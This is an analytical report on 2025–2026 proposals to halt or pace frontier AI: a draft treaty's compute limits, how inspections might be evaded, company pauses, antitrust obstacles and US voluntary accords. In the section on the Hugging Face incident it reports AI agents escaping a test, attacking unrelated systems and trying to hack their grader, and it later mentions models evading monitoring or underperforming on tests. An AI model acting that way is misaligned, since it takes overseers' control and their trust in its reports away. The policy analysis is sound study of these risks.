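Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned the halt into a draft treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, and a technical body would do the daily work. The rules would depend on how much computing power a training run uses.

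| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approved methods only, and American and Chinese inspectors must both consent in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The limit is below the compute leading developers were already using to train models in 2025. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of that year. Companies could keep running those models but could not train new ones at that scale.

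Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Each government would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction.

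The four-month deadline seems unrealistic, because a government could keep to the timetable in the draft's own appendix and still be in breach. Under that timetable, governments would find clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and those of more than 1,000 by the tenth, but would need two years to find the smallest.

The treaty would also ban or control research into better general training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways of spreading a training run over distant sites. Work on particular uses, such as finding new drugs, would remain legal. Penalties would start with extra monitoring, the loss of chips or sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb an offending project, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Before leaving, a country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking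 machines.

### How long a cluster needs to reach the limit

An H100 chip can perform nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and might manage half of that in a well-run training job. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations would take one chip about 11,700 days, a cluster of 16 two years, and a cluster of 1,000 less than 12 days. Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips as the largest cluster that could go unmonitored partly because anyone who cheated with one that size would have to keep it running for two years.

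But the time shrinks as training methods improve. The draft uses an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, while Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The table applies both ends of that range to training a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP at the start.

| H100s | At the start | After 1 year at 3× | After 3 years at 3× | After 1 year at 60× |
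|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 days | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| 100 | 117 days | 39 days | 4 days | 2 days |
| 16 | 2 years | 8 months | 27 days | 12 days |
| 1 | 32 years | 11 years | 14 months | 6 months |

The technical body could lower the limit to keep up, but it would soon be unable to lower it further. At a threefold yearly gain, after a little more than four years a run small enough to need no approval would match one banned at the start. At a sixtyfold gain, this would take less than 14 months.

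This erosion is why the draft restricts research. If the restrictions reduced the yearly gain to 1.3-fold (an invented figure), the same erosion would take more than 17 years. The past estimates come from a period when thousands of people worked on the problem with ever more chips, so progress under a treaty would probably be slower, though nobody knows by how much. The draft also limits an unmonitored cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes, which is too little for a trillion-parameter model but enough for smaller ones.

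### What inspectors could see

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must establish that an operator did the computing it declared, that this computing obeyed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that there are no hidden chips. A cheat will exploit the weakest check, so strengthening the other three does little good.

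Inspectors inside a data centre would recognise it at once from the server racks and cooling equipment. They could count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register, and leave cameras to show whether anyone removed chips later. Governments could start these inspections immediately, but the inspections would not reveal what the chips were computing.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how inspectors could check an operator's computer use. The operator records every job, and inspectors rerun some of them on computers that both sides trust. The inspectors then add up the computing time to see whether enough is unaccounted for to allow a banned run.

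The draft's low limit would make this bookkeeping very demanding. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of them, or more than 99.6% if the centre had 100,000 chips.

A cruder method is to slow the connections between chips, which exchange much more data when they train a large model together than when they run a finished one. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. This would probably need only minor changes to existing equipment and could block the largest training runs. But a single group of 128 H100s could reach the draft's limit in three months, so the groups would have to be smaller or inspectors would need another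 check as well.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | How many chips a declared site has | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Almost any breach | Usable now, but effectiveness unknown |
| Slow connections | That separate groups are not training one model together | Close to existing technology |
| Rerunning declared jobs | Whether the operator's records are true | Needs trusted computers that nobody has built |
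| Power and current sensors | What kind of work chips are doing | Early tests |
| Devices that record data traffic | Whether activity matches the records | In development |
| Security features inside chips | Where a chip is and what it has run | Some exist, but a government could probably defeat them |

Research in 2026 concentrated on sensors and recording devices. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip. The related data include cases where someone hid training inside the work of serving customers. This is the right kind of test, but the conditions are very different from those in a data centre owned by a hostile government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that software for recognising AI training works well with cooperative cloud companies, but nobody has systematically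 tested it against deliberate evasion. Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a large climate simulation.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors could use the recordings as evidence, but would still need other methods to judge whether the work was legal.

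Chips might also report their location. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that answers a message within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the sender. But each chip would need a secret key to prove its identity, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, if research on the hardware succeeds. But they studied activities that use thousands of chips for months, so their optimism does not extend to a treaty that has to find clusters of 17 chips.

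### Where chips could hide

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and asked which part of enforcement would fail first as dangerous models came to need fewer chips. They concluded that efforts to find hidden chips would fail first. Watching known chips would become more expensive but would still work, and tracking new ones should remain possible for some time because so few factories can make them.

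The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. It used public information and looked only for large sites, so governments with sales records and spies could do much better. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run around 10,000 H100s. But sixteen H100s use only about 11 kilowatts, the same as a home charger for an electric car.

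Smuggled chips would be especially hard to account for. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If only 1% of the lower figure stayed hidden, those 1,000 chips could reach the training limit in 12 days. The Chinese government may not know where all of these chips are, and the US government would struggle to tell whether China had honestly failed to find them or was hiding them.

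A cheat could also split the chips among many sites. Sixty-three groups of 16 chips would be as fast as one cluster of 1,000 if they could work together without losing speed. Today's methods lose some speed over slow connections, so the draft restricts research on distributed training, which could reduce that loss. Chips could also be hidden on military bases, where even an honest government might not want foreign inspectors.

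The draft therefore depends heavily on people. It estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for a rival's spies to notice if many disappeared into a secret project. It also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The Soviet germ programme is mixed evidence for this approach, because a defector revealed its size, but only after some sixteen years.

The draft's rule for challenge inspections is seriously flawed because the whole council must agree before one can start. The United States and China could therefore each block a search of its own territory. Under the chemical treaty, on which these inspections are modelled, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Blocking a search would look suspicious, and each country could still use its spies and the continuous monitoring of declared sites. But the rule is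 weakest against the two countries best able to cheat. Denying the accused country a vote would fix this, though it might make both countries less willing to sign.

### Power, force and lost benefits

A treaty that tracks researchers and inspects computers would give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. That is a reason to accept some intrusion if superintelligence is near, but it does not justify every power in the draft. The Executive Council could amend the treaty without the other members' consent, so at first Washington and Beijing could together rewrite everyone else's obligations. MAGIC would be even more open to abuse, because whoever gained control of its laboratory would have the only advanced AI in the world.

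Enforcement against a nuclear-armed country is harder to defend. The draft's precedents for using force are the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the cyberattack and air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, but neither country had nuclear weapons. The draft acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea. It argues that agreeing on force in advance makes the threat clearer and that gathering chips in known places makes them easier to disable. But there would be little reason to trust a promise not to retaliate from a government that had already broken the treaty.

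They mention an alternative to bombing, in which American and Chinese officials install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters. This would be less likely to start a war, but a hacker or a false alarm could disable a country's AI industry. Neither government would easily accept that risk once its hospitals and banks depended on AI.

The benefits lost to a halt depend on how long it lasts. People could still use existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology. But Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might have to last for decades, and future general models might have cured diseases in that time. They regard a 10% chance of human extinction as reason enough to wait, though someone who put the chance at one in ten thousand could reasonably oppose a halt.

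The draft disputes the view that a short pause would be enough because AI systems could do the safety research themselves. It argues that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and that systems capable of solving it may already be dangerous. It concedes that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially.

### Would Washington and Beijing sign?

In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign. They estimated that if only America paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years, so Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join. Members would not sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty. Taiwan, which makes most of these chips, could accept inspections without being a party, as it already does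 for its nuclear plants.

They count the loss of America's technological lead among the treaty's disadvantages. Beijing might think the treaty would preserve that lead, because American companies could keep running the large models they already had, while Chinese companies could not train new ones to match them. China would then be in much the same position as the Soviet Union in 1946. Sharing access to the existing models might answer this objection, but only if Washington trusted China with them.

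The draft suggests starting with smaller steps, such as hotlines, joint declarations and advance notice of large training runs. Nuclear limits developed in a similar way. But these steps would take time, and better methods developed in the meantime would make the final treaty harder to enforce. The draft also assumes that existing models are not yet dangerous enough to need monitoring while they run. That judgment dates from August 2025, before Mythos, and governments might no longer agree with it.

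### What companies would have to give up

Frontier developers would have to stop building ever more capable models. They could still sell access to existing models, and could train smaller ones if they showed inspectors all the code and data. American companies would need a Chinese inspector to sign off on each of these training runs, and vice versa, so either government could hold back a competitor. Researchers might have to let foreign officials interview them and track where they work.

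Chip companies would lose almost as much. Nvidia earns its money by designing better AI chips, and the draft would restrict that research. The Executive Council could also limit how many chips the world's factories make.

Few companies would do this voluntarily, and any that did would lose customers to those that did not. In the United States, Congress would probably have to pass a law requiring it. The draft notes that the government may take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. That compensation could be very large, although the owners would keep their data centres and could still earn money from them. If Congress let the president refuse inspections, as the law implementing the chemical weapons treaty does, the government could protect a company that was cheating.

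China's government has more direct control over its companies, but it also wants them to succeed. Barnett lists company influence as one factor that makes governments more likely to refuse verification. That influence grows as more of the economy depends on AI.

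## The attempts of AI companies to slow down together in 2026

A company that holds back its models while competitors carry on will probably lose customers, staff and investors to them. In 2026 the heads of several frontier developers nevertheless said publicly that the whole industry was moving too fast, though they wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. By early December Anthropic and OpenAI had each slowed some of their own work, but they had not agreed on a common limit. The table separates what each party did from what it asked of others.

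| Date in 2026 | Who | Did or promised | Asked of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 1,386 employees of AI companies | Nothing | US support for building the means to slow down worldwide |
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks | Nothing |
| 12 September | Anthropic | Outside evaluators inside the company | The same from rivals, permission to coordinate, talks with China |
| 12 September | OpenAI | To admit evaluators too | Nothing |
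| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Stopped training and testing its most capable models | Nothing |
| 22 to 30 November | OpenAI | Published how well its models predict text | Shared limits on capability |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Delayed a training run by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before using new models for AI research | A law with a wait of 60 to 90 days |

No law or contract obliges either company to keep these promises. Anthropic sold shares to the public in the autumn, so shareholders could sue if it lied about keeping a promise, but it can still drop one at any time.

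### The July statement and the Hugging Face incident

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that on 4 June two senior Anthropic staff proposed a worldwide agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow, the development of new frontier models.

The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had signatories from many companies, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. It said that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

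The statement probably helped most by showing signatories how many of their competitors' staff agreed with them. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing. If the race is a stag hunt, this reassurance makes restraint easier. But employees signed as individuals, so their signatures do not show what their companies' boards would accept.

People also understand the word "pace" in different ways. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the AI safety specialist Daniel Eth, who compared pausing to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car unless someone could turn it off.

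An accident then happened at OpenAI, when a large group of its AI agents escaped from a test and attacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others to download. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody had told the agents to attack these targets, which were unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. They also tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, published an investigation in late August.

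The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that more capable agents with the same disregard for instructions could do far more. He thought that within six to twelve months a group of such agents might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not say how he had reached this forecast. His other point, that the other companies could not dismiss the attack as a rival's blunder, is easier to support, because similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere.

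### Amodei's three steps and the replies

Amodei gave a second reason for slowing down. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He thought this recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

He had opposed a pause in 2023 because he could not see what researchers would do with the time. Models then were too weak to seriously deceive or manipulate anyone, so they could teach researchers little about how dangerous models behave. By 2026 models could do these things, and he argued that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

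His plan had three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier developer gives outside safety assessors ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its promises and report incidents.
2. *Coordination among democracies.* Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

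Of the three steps, Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators, and the other two depend on this kind of checking. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it would bring in evaluators from several organisations to monitor, among other things, how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The first evaluators had started work by the end of November.

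Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied within hours. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, and promised evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" without committing xAI to anything.

President Trump was hostile to slowing down. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), he said it would give China an advantage. Two days after the essay, he called the idea a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He signed a voluntary accord with leading AI companies later that month, but his first reaction matters because Amodei's second and third steps both depend on the US government.

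### OpenAI stops and restarts

OpenAI's pauses were a different kind of slowdown. Axios reported that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. On 20 September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and it restarted on 1 October.

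OpenAI described its new precautions that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and the company's strongest models continually test whether anything can get out. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI's September pause was not conditional on what anyone else did. It resembled a factory closing a production line after a fault, and rivals were free to use the eleven days to catch up. The pause is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would hold back for months to keep an agreement. But it shows that a leading developer can stop its most advanced training at short notice, which any such agreement would require.

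### Why competition law stands in the way

If AI companies agreed with each other on how fast to develop AI, they could be committing a crime in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually rule a deal between competitors to limit what they sell illegal without asking whether it had good effects. Courts can fine companies up to $100 million and send executives to prison for up to ten years, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

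Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each promised not to release a better model before June. Their customers would have to wait, and each company could go on charging for its old models without fear that the other would overtake it. This would look to a prosecutor much like two manufacturers agreeing to keep a better product off the market.

Antitrust authorities have acted against carmakers over similar agreements. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American manufacturers of agreeing to hold back pollution-control devices, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete at cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

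AI companies could answer that they would be holding back something dangerous, not something useful as the carmakers did. But the US Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument in 1978. A society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that companies in a market cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, a question only Congress can decide.

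A company may still slow down on its own, even in the hope that others will follow. The risk begins when executives assure one another that they will all slow down. This may be one reason why OpenAI later proposed that laboratories adopt common limits individually.

Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would permit the companies' safety talks. The government would not have to join the talks. Permission could take several forms, which protect companies to different degrees.

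| Form of permission | What it would do | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A letter from the Justice Department | State that the department does not intend to sue | Customers and state governments could still sue |
| An agreement under the Defense Production Act of 1950 | Give companies a defence in antitrust cases | The government must approve it as serving national defence |
| An exemption passed by Congress | Make the talks, or a pact, legal | Other countries' laws |
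| A law that sets the pace itself | Remove the need for any agreement between companies | Whether the limit is a good one |

A pact that was legal in the United States could still bring a fine in Europe. Constantin explains that the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so companies cannot ask Brussels for one. EU guidance gives rivals some protection when they set standards together, but only for sustainability standards.

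In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because executives who may legally discuss when to release a model could easily go on to discuss what to charge for it. Officials could reduce this danger by attending the meetings and publishing the minutes, though Amodei's version of the exemption would not require them to attend. The pact would also be unstable even with an exemption, because each company could still gain by quietly going faster than it had promised.

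### Five principles and a six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Amodei moved from asking for permission to asking for a law. He listed five principles:

- Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models, and the government can block a model that presents an unacceptable risk.
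- Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
- A new model that is much more capable than its predecessors may not help to improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days.
- The government paces the frontier, with safety and security improving before capabilities pass certain thresholds.

The waiting period is the most original of these. AI companies have used models in their own research for years, for example to write code that filters data, so a complete ban would be impractical. Amodei wanted to prevent the extreme case, in which each model builds the next with no human involvement or understanding. The waiting period would give people time to examine each model before it helped build another.

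Mowshowitz (2026) highlights two further conditions in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he did not want compliance with the federal law to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause.

Anthropic's own commitments were smaller. It put off pretraining its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and it adopted a 14-day waiting period "as an experiment". *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff moved to safety work and that Amodei called the delay "very substantial".

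### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says the figure comes from the group's computer model of how AI progress speeds up as AI systems take over AI research. The estimate is how much later the simulated systems reach the same level of ability, assuming Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

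A simpler calculation shows how a six-week delay in training can set a company back by only a few days. If research continues during the delay, the run that starts in January will use January's better methods, so the company mainly loses 42 days of the new model's help. If that model would have made research 6% faster (an invented number), the loss is 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days of progress.

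A waiting period achieves more because it applies to every new frontier model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. Their results are in the last column of the table below, and Lifland's are in the other two.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
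|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | At least 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | About 2 months | Up to 5 months | Not estimated |

Lifland gave one range for waits of 60 to 90 days, and the table splits that range between the two rows. The figures assume that the rule takes effect immediately and covers every improvement, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain.

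The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of runaway self-improvement and superintelligence. If all research stopped during each 14-day wait, the six waits would add 84 days. Gould and Bostock estimate that the delay would be less than half that if research continued.

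They mainly complain that Amodei hoped for an extra year or two but proposed a measure that would gain about four months. Häggström compares the AI industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that Amodei is offering to slow to 85. Amodei himself called the 14 days a "first small step", and Lifland agrees that it is useful practice. But all these estimates come from a single model. If AI systems contribute less to research than in this model, withholding the newest one from researchers would delay progress less, but there would also be less acceleration to prevent.

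### A speed limit measured in perplexity

OpenAI's proposal would limit how capable AI becomes, not how soon a company may use it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that laboratories would agree on a series of such limits and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

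A limit needs a measure, and on 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Models actually work with fragments of words.) Suppose it gives the four words that follow probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The product of these is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. On average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.8 equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which here is about 1.04.

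Perplexity has an advantage over the draft treaties' limits on computing power, because perplexity falls when methods improve, even if the number of chips stays the same. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, quotes an Anthropic co-founder as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took far fewer. California's AI law uses that figure to define a frontier model, so a rule based on computing power alone can miss some of the models it is meant to cover.

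Comparing companies fairly would require testing all their models on the same text, and it would have to be text that none of them had seen in training. The companies would also have to reveal more than they like. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea but raised three objections, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out with figures.

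Pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 had much more reinforcement learning and scored 142.5 on Anthropic's overall scale of ability, while GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

Companies could also cheat easily. Developers have a reason to make their models look better on most tests, but here they would want a worse score. Kaplan thinks small changes to training could raise the loss without making the model weaker.

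His third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models with unintended aims. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this kind of training, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would keep the loss as one measure and add three more: a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These additions answer the first objection well but only partly address cheating. A model can also underperform on a test of ability, either because its developer trained it to or because it recognises the test.

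Kaplan's third objection also applies to Anthropic's own six-week delay in pretraining, during which other research continued. His charts include an unreleased model from November that is much more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released. An outside observer who saw only the delay and the held-back releases would have underestimated how fast the company was progressing.

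The exchange of figures was still a small success. OpenAI published its numbers without knowing whether anyone would reciprocate, and Anthropic published its own within two weeks. The companies didn't need an agreement to do this, but they were only sharing information, and neither had to give up a model.

### Should the companies be in charge?

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, thinks Amodei is right about the race but is the wrong person to end it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when the first essay appeared. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf also criticizes the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, arguing that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them,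 while METR has no power to punish anyone.

Amodei answers that he wants the government to have that power. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Anthropic published before the first essay, had already proposed letting the government stop or discourage the release of models that carry a serious risk of catastrophe. The right to publish also gives evaluators some influence even without penalties, since a damaging report could drive away a company's customers. But until a law passes, Anthropic decides which evaluators to admit and can end their access. Karpf's criticism applies more to the voluntary measures than to the proposed law.

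### Who would gain from a slower race?

Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, argues that slowing the frontier is a "moat" that protects the companies already there. Whether it does so depends on the rule. Suppose the leader scores 100 on a scale of ability and a follower scores 80. If nobody may pass 110, the follower can catch up. If nobody may gain more than five points a year, the follower will stay 20 points behind. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it delays the leader but not the follower. OpenAI's limits would work like the cap at 110.

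Leading companies could profit even from a rule that let others catch up, because they could spend less on the next model and earn more from the current one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of its delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it fits the view that so short a delay costs little.

Amodei argues that competition can also push companies towards safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which often then become interested in the practice. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead by example, which encourages others to race too. The effect is likely to be strongest for practices that cost little.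 OpenAI promised to match the evaluators within hours, but matching a delay of several months would mean giving up sales.

### China and the models anyone can download

None of these promises binds a Chinese developer, and nobody can impose a waiting period on a model that anyone can download. Trump's objection that China would gain has some force. Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company could catch up in about six months. If that is right and nothing slows China as well, the four-month delay that a 60-day wait might cause would use up much of the American lead, and the one- or two-year delay that Amodei hopes for would use up all of it.

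He expects export controls to do that. His second essay asks the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he supports three bills that would tighten them. This plan is a coherent way to preserve an American lead, but it is less likely to win China's agreement because it asks Beijing to cooperate in its own relative decline. American companies also disagree about it. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had disagreed about China and open-source AI all year.

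The worry about China has a partial answer. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that Chinese developers gain from American progress by stealing models or by "distilling" them, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would slow down somewhat too. This would help most while Chinese developers were still behind, and would stop helping if they took the lead.

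Lifland doubts that a domestic slowdown can be enough, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. If a year or two is enough, export controls and a modest American slowdown might provide that time, but if the work takes a decade, only a plan that includes China could provide enough.

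## The White House accord: companies that supervise themselves

Amodei's proposed law needs a government willing to set limits for AI companies, and the Trump administration has preferred to let the companies set their own. In 2026 it made two voluntary arrangements with them. One lets officials test new models before release, and the other, the White House accord, commits companies to supervising their own safety work. A government and its companies should find it easier to coordinate than rival states, because they share courts, a market and a wish to stay ahead of China. So far they have agreed on procedures but not on any limit to what the companies may build.

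### Thirty days of early access

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. A voluntary review replaced it on 2 June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Trump had postponed signing a similar policy in May because he feared it could dull America's technological edge (Newsday, 2026). He reportedly changed his mind after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access to new models, and Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the final order asked for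 a month.

The order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026) leaves the main decision, which models count as "covered frontier models", to the director of the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service. The director decides using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", who get it early partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order expressly rules out a compulsory licence. Because the threshold depends on hacking ability alone, a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing germs could fall outside it.

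Officials presented the finished framework to the leading companies at the White House on 4 August. The companies accepted it, and the government decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026) pieced together its contents from people who knew about the briefing in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework reportedly covers closed models (those whose developers do not publish the trained parameters) that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a "national-security risk", but officials had not clearly defined either term. It would also restrict the developer's own employees' access to a model during the review. Most proposals ignore what companies do with unreleased models, and this restriction could close that gap. One such model took part in the Hugging Face attack.

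The framework appears to leave out models that anyone can download, including those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Washington could not make Chinese developers take part anyway, and it can test their models only after they are released. Smaller American developers of open models worry that customers will prefer rivals' products that seem to have government approval.

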